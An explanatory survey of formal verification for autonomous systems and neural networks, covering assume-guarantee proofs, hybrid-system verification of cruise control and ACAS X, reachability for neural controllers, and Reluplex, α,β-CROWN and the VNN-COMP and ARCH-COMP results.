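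These proofs do not cover the control system, the accuracy of the sensors, or corrupted or malicious messages. Fisher told a 2015 workshop that verifying the agent shows what the system tries to do and why, but not what it does. The method also requires an agent whose beliefs are explicit entries in a program, so it cannot check a neural network that goes straight from camera images to steering commands.

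### Combining proofs about components

The rescue study had a second robot, which lifts rubble. Dennis and colleagues proved that the searching robot sends a message when it believes it has found someone, and separately that the lifting robot, once it receives such a message, eventually believes the person is free. If every message arrives, the two proofs together imply that whenever the searching robot believes it has found someone, the lifting robot will eventually believe that person is free. Dennis and colleagues reached this result without exploring the robots' joint behavior.

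This is assume-guarantee reasoning. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give its simplest rule, for components M₁ and M₂, an assumption A and a property P:

if M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds, and M₂ guarantees A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P

Take a car that travels at 20 m/s toward a stationary obstacle. Its brakes act after a delay of 0.5 s and then slow it by 8 m/s². The distance it needs is

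20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 8) = 10 + 25 = 35 m

Here P is the requirement that the car doesn't hit the obstacle, M₁ is the car with its brakes and their controller, and M₂ is the distance sensor. A is the assumption that the sensor errs by at most 2 m. If the controller orders braking when the sensor reads 37 m, the true distance is at least 35 m, which is provably enough to stop. In the worst case the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle. The half second has to include any wait between readings, because the car covers 2 m every tenth of a second.

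The proof about M₁ takes one line of arithmetic, but the proof about the whole car also needs A. For a laser rangefinder, the manufacturer can justify an error bound from physics and calibration. If the distance comes from a camera and a neural network, the engineers usually have only test results. A network whose estimates were within 2 m of the true distance on a million test images may still fail to detect a pedestrian in unusual clothes, and then the theorem implies nothing about what the car will do.

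### Proofs about decisions and motion

Real traffic is harder to verify than this example because the car ahead also moves and the controller keeps making new decisions. Systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion are called hybrid systems. Tools can analyze some of them automatically, but only if the equations of motion are simple enough. Platzer's tool KeYmaera handles a wider range of systems. Its users write the controller and the equations of motion in a small programming language and then guide the proof. According to Dennis and colleagues, this takes time and considerable skill but yields more general results.

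One KeYmaera proof, by Sarah Loos and colleagues, concerns cars with adaptive cruise control. Its central step is a condition for when a following car may do something other than brake. In the worst case, the follower speeds up at its maximum rate A for its whole reaction time ε and then brakes at only b, the weakest braking it can count on, while the leader brakes at the strongest possible rate B. With positions x and speeds v, and the subscripts f for the follower and l for the leader, the follower is safe if

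x_f + (ε·v_f + A·ε²/2) + (v_f + A·ε)²/(2b) < x_l + v_l²/(2B)

The left side is where the follower would stop, and the right side is where the leader would stop. For a stationary obstacle and a car that cannot speed up, the condition requires a gap of more than 35 m at 20 m/s, as in the braking example. If the car can accelerate at 2 m/s² during the half second, the required gap rises to about 37.8 m.

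Loos and colleagues extended the proof from two cars in one lane to any number of cars on a motorway with any number of lanes. The theorem covers every controller that respects the condition, because the follower in the model can choose any possible acceleration while the condition holds. Shields for learning agents use the same principle. Dennis and colleagues then wrote a cruise-control agent with goals such as driving at the speed limit and overtaking slower cars. They proved that it accelerates only when it believes its distance is safe and changes lanes only when it believes doing so is safe. Together the two proofs support a strong conclusion about the whole car, provided that its belief about safety is correct.

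Platzer's group also applied KeYmaera to ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision with another aircraft. They proved which positions and speeds make given advice safe, under stated assumptions about how the pilots respond. They then compared these conditions with the advice of a version in development at the time and found conflicts.

### Neural networks as controllers

A neural network can also replace the controller. To verify such a system, a tool starts from a set of possible initial states. It computes a range that contains every command the network could output for those states, and then a set, called a reachable set, that contains every state the machine could reach before the next command. It repeats these two steps until the end of the period being checked. If no reachable set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe throughout that period from every initial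 state in the set.

The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow at every step. Suppose the controller's command is u = −x and each step changes the state x to x + 0.1u. If x lies between 1 and 2, then u lies between −2 and −1. A tool that doesn't track which u belongs to which x will compute a range of 0.8 to 1.9 for the new state, but the true range is 0.9 to 1.8. The true range shrinks by 10 percent per step while the computed range widens by 10 percent, so after 50 steps the computed range is more than 100 times its original width. Practical tools limit this growth by tracking how u depends on x, or by cutting the initial set into small pieces.

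Researchers compare such tools every year at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition. In its 2026 round for neural controllers, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, according to Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. The networks have at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons, and no controller has more than 12 inputs or 6 outputs, apart from one benchmark whose networks score nine possible pieces of advice. Four of the benchmarks give an idea of the range:

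| Benchmark | Controller | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 layers of 20 neurons | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead brakes | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 3 hidden layers of 64 neurons | Reach a target altitude and stay there, within 5 s | One tool proved it in 33 s and another in 58 minutes, and a third could not decide |
| Robot navigation | 2 hidden layers of 64 neurons | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 s | Two tools proved it for an ordinary controller, and all four for one trained to be robust |
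| Spacecraft docking | 2 hidden layers of 256 neurons | Stay below a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 s | No tool proved it for the full set of starting states |

The tools also found real violations. Three tools showed that the controller of a simulated airplane leaves its permitted range within two seconds. In another benchmark, a neural version of ACAS X, one aircraft descends toward another about 130 feet below it. The requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools checked only one fixed rule for choosing at a time. When the pilot always chose the middle option, the tools proved the two slower descents safe and found violations for the two faster ones.

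A controller's training can affect verification time as much as its size does. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one trained the ordinary way, on single points, and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states.

Sasaki and colleagues reused the 2025 benchmarks and found essentially the same results, although one tool had become much faster. AI-written proofs have transformed software verification, but this competition shows no comparable improvement. Its benchmarks also give every controller the machine's exact state. The cruise controller, for example, receives the true distance to the car ahead, so even a perfect score would not account for the sensor error in the braking example.

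### No specification for a pedestrian

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, explain why perception is so difficult to include. A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. For a chip or a device driver, engineers can usually supply all three. For a car in city traffic, each is a problem:

- **The environment.** It may be impossible even to list the relevant features of rush-hour traffic. Engineers could allow for every conceivable behavior of other road users, but the verifier would then report so many unrealistic failures that its results would be useless.
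- **The system.** A trained network has too many parameters for an exact analysis of the whole car, and it may change as it learns from new data.
- **The property.** Nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so there is no formal statement of what a pedestrian detector should do.

The missing specification is the most basic of the three obstacles, because neither a faster verifier nor a smaller network would remove it. Developers train a detector on images that people have labeled, but those labels don't specify the correct output for any other image. Researchers can still prove narrower properties of a network on its own, such as that slight changes to one image do not change its output. But if the network misses a pedestrian in that image, the proof shows only that it will also miss the pedestrian in slightly changed versions.

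Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behavior of the whole car rather than that of its perception network. For example, they would require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves, which is easy to state. *VERIFAI* (2019) presents a toolkit that follows this approach, testing perception components inside a simulated system against a requirement for the whole system. The simulator tracks every pedestrian's position, so it can detect a violation. On a real road, the car has only its sensors to locate pedestrians.

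Seshia and colleagues also suggest that the car monitor the assumptions behind its proof while it drives. Some assumptions are easy to monitor, such as a limit on the speed of a vehicle the car can see. The assumption that the car has detected everyone on the road is much harder to monitor, because that requires a second, more reliable way of detecting people.

### How far the theory of composition has come

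Seshia and colleagues noted that theories of compositional design existed for digital circuits and embedded systems but not yet for AI-based systems. Two years later, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed using assume-guarantee reasoning for such systems and identified choosing suitable assumptions as the main challenge.

By 2023 a program could compute the assumption about perception that a safety proof needs. Păsăreanu and colleagues studied an experimental system that keeps an airplane near the center line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network, estimates the plane's position and heading from camera images. The plane must stay within 8 m of the center line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it. The researchers left the camera and the network out of the model and computed the weakest assumption, a condition that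 a perception system meets exactly when the complete system is safe.

In the coarsest version of the model, position and heading each have three possible values, so the network has nine possible outputs. If the plane is on the right side of the taxiway and turned to the right, three of the nine are acceptable, and each makes the controller turn left. Two of these three give the wrong position or heading, but the error is harmless. This is an advance on requiring perfect perception, and an industrial partner was using the results to help write requirements for the network.

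The rule also requires a proof that the network satisfies the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider such a proof infeasible, so they turned the assumption into a monitor that checks the network's outputs while the plane moves. The monitor has no access to the plane's true position, but it can guarantee safety in the model because the plane there starts from a known place and each command moves it by a known amount. Wind or a slippery surface would make those movements unpredictable. For two versions of the network, the probability of an alarm approached 1 as the run grew longer. A practical system would therefore need a safe response to alarms, such as stopping the plane.

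In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues measured the errors of the neural network TaxiNet instead of assuming a limit on them. TaxiNet estimated the plane's heading correctly in 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones. For each lighting condition, they recorded how often each true state led to each estimate. They combined these frequencies with a model of the controller and the plane to calculate the probability that the plane strays too far from the center line.

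The results for separate stretches of taxiway can be combined. If a bright stretch comes before a dark one, the total probability of an error is the probability of one in the bright stretch plus, for each possible state, the probability of reaching the dark stretch in that state multiplied by the probability of an error from there. Watson and colleagues also derived rules that bound the total when nobody knows how often or in what order the conditions will occur.

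The method works for networks of any size because it doesn't analyze their internals. But the final probability is only as accurate as the measurements, which came from a fixed collection of images. The model also treats the network's error at each step as dependent only on the plane's state, not on earlier errors. In reality, a shadow that causes an error in one image will probably cause one in the next, so dangerous runs of errors may be more common than the model predicts.

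The theory has always had a rule for combining proofs. Since 2016 researchers have learned to compute what a perception system must deliver and to estimate how often it fails, but they still cannot prove that it delivers this on a real road. Their successes also depend on components exchanging only simple information, such as a distance, a heading or one of a few commands. The richer agents for which Russell and colleagues wanted an "algebra" of designs are not limited in this way. The parts of an agent built from language models, for instance, may exchange whole paragraphs of text, and it is hard to see what condition on a paragraph could replace a bound such as "within 2 m".

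## What can be proved about a trained neural network

The safety proof for the taxiing airplane needed a guarantee about its neural network, and the researchers could only monitor the network instead. For some networks such guarantees are possible. A network that has finished training is a fixed mathematical function f, which takes a list of numbers x, such as sensor readings or pixel values, and returns another list, f(x). A claim about it combines the network with a set of inputs X and a condition P on the output:

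f(x) satisfies P for every x in X

A neural network verifier tries to settle such claims, usually by searching for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates P. Finding one disproves the claim, and showing that none exists proves it.

### Properties with and without a formula

The most common property is local robustness. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every input whose numbers each differ from those of x by at most δ. For a photograph, X is then the infinite set of versions in which no pixel has changed by more than δ, so the proof covers only images close to that photograph.

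Other properties cover a whole region of inputs that an engineer has described. For a collision avoidance network, X might contain every situation in which another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and approaching, and P might be that the network does not output "clear of conflict". Such a proof is more useful, but someone has to be able to express both the situation and the right response in numbers. Global robustness covers all inputs and requires similar outputs for any two that are similar. To check it, a verifier has to analyze two copies of the network side by side, which Katz and colleagues managed only for small networks.

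Many properties that people want from an AI system, such as honesty in a language model, have no formula. The set of inputs X is easy to define, for example as every question of up to a thousand words. But the condition P would have to determine, from the question and the answer, whether the model was stating what it takes to be true, and nobody can write that down. A developer could prove a substitute, such as that the model never gives a certain word a probability above 1 percent, but an answer can mislead without using that word.

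### A network with two hidden units

A very small network is enough to show how verification works. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

A ReLU, the most common kind of network unit, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The claim to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, tracks the range of each quantity through the network. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. The first unit outputs 2 only when x₂ is 1, and the second only when x₂ is −1, so they can never both output 2 at once. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the two units as if they had separate inputs.

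An exact method considers each unit as either on (passing its input through) or off (outputting zero). Two units have four on/off patterns, and within each pattern the network is linear:

| First unit | Second unit | Output y | Largest value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2, and the claim holds. Finding the largest value in each row is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even with thousands of variables.

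A third method is to divide the input ranges into smaller parts. If the verifier splits the range of x₂ into four equal parts and applies interval arithmetic to each, the bound falls to 2.5 in each part, which is just enough. For example, when x₂ is between 0.5 and 1, the first unit outputs at most 2 and the second at most 0.5. This method works well for networks with few inputs. Splitting each input's range into ten parts gives 100,000 cases for five inputs, but 10²⁰ for twenty.

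### Why the problem is hard

A network of n units can have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Most of these patterns may be impossible. With two inputs and a single layer of 300 units, for example, at most 45,151 can occur, because each unit switches on or off along a straight line and 300 lines cut a plane into at most that many pieces. More inputs and more layers allow many more patterns, and it isn't known in advance which of them are possible.

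Katz and colleagues argued that no method is likely to avoid this difficulty in every case, because searching for a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is easy to check once found, but a fast method for always finding one could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Computer scientists generally believe no such method exists.

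The proof shows that a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which is known to be NP-complete. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and replaces "not c" by 1 − c. For a clause with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

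1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

For each clause in a 3-SAT formula, the network computes a value that is 1 if at least one of the clause's three terms is true and 0 if all three are false. It then adds the values for all m clauses. The output can reach m exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier could be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

The argument requires every input to be exactly 0 or 1, but a network also accepts any number in between. If all the inputs are one half, the three terms of every clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true even when the puzzle has no solution. Katz and colleagues added units meant to exclude such inputs, but one half still satisfies the condition they imposed. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. One condition that works is ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) = ε for some small ε. For inputs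 from 0 to 1, it holds only at 0 and 1.

Sälzer and Lange also closed a gap in the other half of the proof, which must show that a solution is easy to check. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they had not shown that the input could be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLU units are on and then solve a linear program. The problem stays NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so the difficulty doesn't depend on having many layers. If the number of ReLU units is capped, though, the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the rest of the network.

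NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Networks trained for useful tasks are not built to encode hard logic problems, and a verifier may settle many questions about them by examining only a tiny fraction of the activation patterns.

### What existed in 2015

Russell and colleagues cited three works on verifying neural networks. In one of them, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella presented what was, to their knowledge, the first formal verification of a function learned by a neural network. Their network used three hidden units to predict the position of an industrial robot arm's hand along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. The hand was within 0.35 m of the center in all 141 training examples, and the goal was to prove that the network would never predict a position outside that range.

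The three units used the logistic function, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. Pulina and Tacchella replaced the curve with a row of boxes of width p. The curve's slope is never more than 1/4, so a box of height p/4 is tall enough to contain its piece of the curve. If this coarser network is safe, the real one is too. If the coarser network has a counterexample, the tool tries it on the real network. A counterexample that fails there comes only from the coarseness of the boxes, so the tool narrows them and starts again.

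The tool proved a range of ±0.575 m in about six seconds. For ±0.55 m, it found inputs that took the real network outside the range, so the network did not have the desired property. Retraining the network on the false counterexamples let the tool prove a narrower range of ±0.45 m. For an easier range, making the boxes 100 times narrower to gain precision raised the solver's time from 0.13 seconds to about 27 hours.

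decomposition.al's *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), a blog post, points out that even a beginner's exercise in recognizing handwritten digits used far larger networks. It also questions the choice of problem. A simple final step that cuts off any output outside the range would guarantee the property without a proof, and anyone who knows the joint angles can calculate the position of the hand exactly, without a network.

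### How Reluplex works

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to find values that satisfy a set of linear equations and bounds. Simplex starts with values that satisfy the equations but may break some of the bounds, and repairs one bound at a time. To raise a variable that is too low, it changes another variable in the same equation that can still move within its own bounds. This may push a third variable out of bounds, which then needs repair too. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation can move in the direction needed to correct it, the problem has no solution.

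Simplex can't represent a ReLU, because a ReLU is not linear. Katz and colleagues therefore gave each unit two variables, b for its input and a for its output, and allowed the rule a = ReLU(b) to be broken for a while, just as simplex allows broken bounds. In the two-unit network, the equations are b₁ = x₁ + x₂, b₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = a₁ + a₂. Suppose the question is whether y can reach 1. With every variable starting at 0, the search could go as follows:

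1. y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 1. To keep the equation for y true, it also raises a₁ to 1.
2. Now a₁ is 1 but b₁ is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule. Reluplex raises b₁ to 1, and x₁ to 1 to match.
3. The change to x₁ has made b₂ equal to 1 while a₂ is still 0. Reluplex raises a₂ to 1, which lifts y to 2.

Everything now holds, so the input (1, 0) shows that y can reach 1. Reluplex never had to choose an on/off pattern.

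Proving that y stays below 2.5 means showing that no solution has y ≥ 2.5. The limits on the inputs keep b₁ and b₂ at or below 2, so a₁ and a₂ are also at most 2. For y to reach 2.5, a₁ and a₂ would each have to be at least 0.5, so both units would have to be on. But when both are on, y equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. This contradiction completes the proof, with no need to check the other three patterns.

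Repairs and bounds are not enough for larger networks, so Reluplex also splits the problem into cases. In the experiments, it did this once it had repaired the same unit five times, creating one case with the unit on and one with it off. Each case has one fewer ReLU rule. When a case ends in a contradiction, Reluplex works out which earlier split was responsible and can undo several splits at once. At worst, it splits on all n units and faces all 2ⁿ patterns, which would be hopelessly slow. Because the number of patterns is finite, the search always ends, so the method is complete. In practice, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest. The method is also sound in theory, but the program rounds its numbers for speed, which weakens that guarantee.

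### The ACAS Xu study

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, the version of the collision avoidance system ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict or advises it to turn left or right, either weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second). The designers had computed scores for these five options in advance and stored them in a table. The table covered 120 million situations and took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained a neural network to approximate it in about a thousandth of the space (*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2018).

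Katz and colleagues verified a later design with 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and one of nine values for the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft), 300 ReLU units in six layers, and five outputs.

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours for each. The best of the five answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. They then wrote ten properties of the kind an engineer might want. Seven of them show the range of results:

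| Situation | Required output | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder 1,500–1,800 feet ahead and approaching fast | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Intruder equally close ahead, flying the same way but slower | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
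| Intruder far away and not ahead | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right" | "Strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The violation was a real fault. Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's, confirming a discrepancy also seen in simulations, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. Another property failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the fault was in the requirement, under which "clear of conflict" could never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, which Katz and colleagues judged acceptable.

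They also tested local robustness at five points. At one of them, input changes of up to 0.05 could alter the advice, but changes of up to 0.025 could not. At another, proving robustness took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

Faster methods have since made some of these proofs routine. The property that took Reluplex 50 hours is now a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, in MathWorks' documentation for a commercial product.

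### What the proofs left out

None of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft avoid each other, because each concerns a single piece of advice, while a collision depends on a series of them and on how the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the complete system by working backward from every possible collision, with positions, speeds and headings rounded to a grid. They computed which situations one second earlier could have led to each collision under the networks' advice, and repeated this step until they either ran out of earlier situations or reached one in which the aircraft were still out of range of each other.

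They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. Even so, they found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, steer the aircraft into a collision. Julian and colleagues had simulated millions of encounters with their earlier network and found it better than the table on most measures. Such collisions may therefore be rare, but neither the simulations nor the ten properties had ruled them out.

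A comparison by Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, casts doubt on how well the networks copy the table. They checked five of the 45 networks against the tables for every stored situation. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of cases where the tables give "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of cases where the tables call for a turn. Some of the disagreement may come from different versions of the system, since these tables cover about 450 million situations and the table Julian and colleagues describe covers 120 million.

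Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten properties on the tables and found that four fail in at least one table. But Katz and colleagues had stated two of the four only for cases where the previous advice was "clear of conflict", and the table satisfies them in those cases. The other two concern scores, which Boniol and colleagues did not keep when they converted the tables, so the comparison is loose. Still, nobody had established that the tables met the requirements imposed on the networks trained to imitate them.

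### Why ACAS Xu suited verification

ACAS Xu has several advantages that a pedestrian detector lacks, and they made its specification unusually easy to write. Its inputs are physical quantities, so "ahead and approaching" translates directly into ranges of feet, radians and feet per second. Engineers can compare a surprising output with the table's answer to tell whether it is an error. Having only five inputs also limits the number of possible patterns and makes it practical to divide the input set.

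The same features make the network easier to replace. Boniol and colleagues stored the tables' advice exactly in diagrams of 2 to 3 megabytes each, which a computer can check directly against a property. The diagrams leave out the scores, which the system needs when it faces several intruders at once, so they are not yet a full replacement. The hand position in Pulina and Tacchella's study did not require a network either. Neural networks are most valuable where nobody has a table or a formula, but in those cases there is usually no specification to verify the network against.

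The later networks most similar to those of ACAS Xu are the small neural controllers in the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, most of which also have few inputs. These controllers have no table to imitate, but the equations of motion make it possible to define a safe result. A few networks outside robotics can also be checked against a clear standard. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists two benchmarks with such networks, alongside ACAS Xu itself. The nn4sys benchmark includes networks that predict where a database stores a record, which can be checked against the record's actual position. The networks in ml4acopf predict how to run a power grid, and their predictions can be checked against the laws of electricity.

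Other benchmarks in the competition are image classifiers. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, adapts Reluplex to the convolutional networks common in image recognition. But these classifiers lack a specification for the same reason as the pedestrian detector, so researchers can usually prove only local robustness around pictures they already have.

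## How network verifiers were scaled up and how far they reach

Reluplex needed hours or days for some questions about networks with 300 ReLU units. By 2026, verifiers could settle some questions about an image network with 138 million parameters. Most of this progress comes from computing rough bounds quickly, then examining separate cases only where those bounds don't settle the question.

### Bounds made of straight lines

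The two-unit network from the previous section computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 2.5. Interval arithmetic could only show that y is at most 4. Bound propagation gives a tighter bound because it bounds each unit with linear functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers.

Write z for a unit's input and h for its output. In this network z lies between −2 and 2. The graph of the ReLU is flat at zero up to z = 0 and then rises to 2. A straight line between its two end points never falls below it, so

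h ≤ 0.5z + 1

Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, this line encloses the graph in a triangle, and researchers call it the triangle relaxation. Applied to both units, it gives

y ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The two x₂ terms cancel, which brings the bound down from 4 to 3. That is still too loose to prove the claim.

In a network with many layers, the verifier starts at the output and works backward. It replaces each unit in the last layer with a linear expression in the layer before, adds up the coefficients, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very fast.

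For the lower bound, the verifier can use h ≥ αz with any α between 0 and 1, because the line h = αz then lies on or below the graph. Setting α = 1 for both units gives y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2, while setting α = 0 for both gives the exact bound, y ≥ 0. In a larger network, the best α differs from unit to unit.

The looseness comes only from unstable units, those whose input can be either positive or negative. If z could only range from 0.5 to 1, the unit would always be on and h would equal z exactly. Few units are unstable when the set of permitted inputs is small, so verifiers can handle a large network if they only have to consider tiny changes to one input.

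### Splitting into cases

The bound of 3 leaves the claim about the two-unit network open, so the verifier splits the problem according to whether the first unit is on or off:

- **First unit off.** It outputs 0, so y is just the second unit's output, which is at most 2. This settles the case.
- **First unit on.** It outputs x₁ + x₂. The second unit still needs its line, so y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3. This case stays open, and the verifier splits it again:
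  - **Second unit on.** Then y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
  - **Second unit off.** Then y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.

This method, called branch and bound, needed three cases here instead of the four on/off patterns. The reduction grows quickly with network size. In a network of 300 units, settling one case after 20 splits covers up to 2²⁸⁰ patterns. Like Reluplex, the method can be complete for ReLU networks, but it may then take far too long.

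Splitting a poorly chosen unit doubles the work and barely improves the bounds, so much research concerns which unit to split next. Most verifiers also search for a counterexample first, because finding one makes the rest unnecessary.

### From integer programs to α,β-CROWN

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2019), Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake handed the whole problem to a general solver. A mixed-integer program consists of linear constraints in which some variables have to be whole numbers. Each unstable unit gets a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. For z between −2 and 2, the constraints are

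h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a)

The constraints force h to equal z when a = 1 and 0 when a = 0, so the encoding is exact. To get a quick bound, the solver temporarily lets a be a fraction. The highest value h can then reach is 0.5z + 1, at a = (z + 2)/4, so the solver is also using the triangle relaxation. But it solves a linear program for every case, which becomes slow when a network has many thousands of units.

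Two groups developed methods that avoid solving the linear programs, CROWN in 2018 and DeepPoly in 2019. Both methods give each unit one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, then substitute these backward through the layers to compute numerical bounds. The results can be somewhat looser than those of a linear program, but they take much less time to compute.

α,β-CROWN, developed by Huan Zhang's group at the University of Illinois and collaborators elsewhere, adds branch and bound to this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reproduce the group's account of how it works. The α in the name stands for the adjustable slopes of the lower lines. The verifier improves them step by step, much as training improves a network's weights.

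The β makes use of what each case assumes. Suppose a case assumes that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and the verifier needs an upper bound on 2x₁ + x₂. The input ranges alone give 3. But −(x₁ + x₂) is never negative in this case, so adding it can only make the expression larger:

2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ + x₂) = x₁ ≤ 1

β is the multiple of the extra term that the verifier adds, which is 1 here, and the verifier adjusts β in the same way as α. It can therefore take the assumptions into account without a linear program, and a GPU can process large batches of cases at once.

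Later versions add cutting planes, which are constraints that link several units. If the verifier has already ruled out a counterexample with units 3 and 7 both on, then any remaining counterexample must satisfy a₃ + a₇ ≤ 1, and this constraint tightens the bounds in other cases. In 2025 the group added a way to discard parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues report that this cut the running time by more than half on some neural controller problems.

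### The annual competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, 0 for no answer, and -150 for a wrong answer. The organizers run all tools on rented computers of equal cost, with at most one mid-range GPU. Scores on each benchmark (a set of related questions) are scaled so that the best tool gets 100, so a benchmark with 12 questions counts as much as one with 1,080.

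Zhang's group has won the competition every year since 2021. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reports the fourth win in a row, and two more followed. In 2025 eight teams entered, one withdrew, and the group's α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600 on the 16 benchmarks of the regular track. An extended track had nine more benchmarks, which fewer than half of the participants had voted for.

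In July 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also settled all 245 questions in the extended track. These benchmarks give an idea of its results:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Permitted inputs | Proved | Counter-example | No correct answer |
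|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The situations from the Reluplex study | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 values of a photograph | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to a photograph | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| MetaRoom | 0.5–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Changes of up to 15 units per pixel value | 0 | 36 | 9 |
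| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 of the brightness range | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Verifiers have become much faster on ACAS Xu. Three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question, including those that Reluplex had left open or spent more than a day on. Some of the speedup comes from better hardware, but splitting the problem into smaller cases, as branch and bound does, also matters a great deal. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses bound propagation without branch and bound, proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

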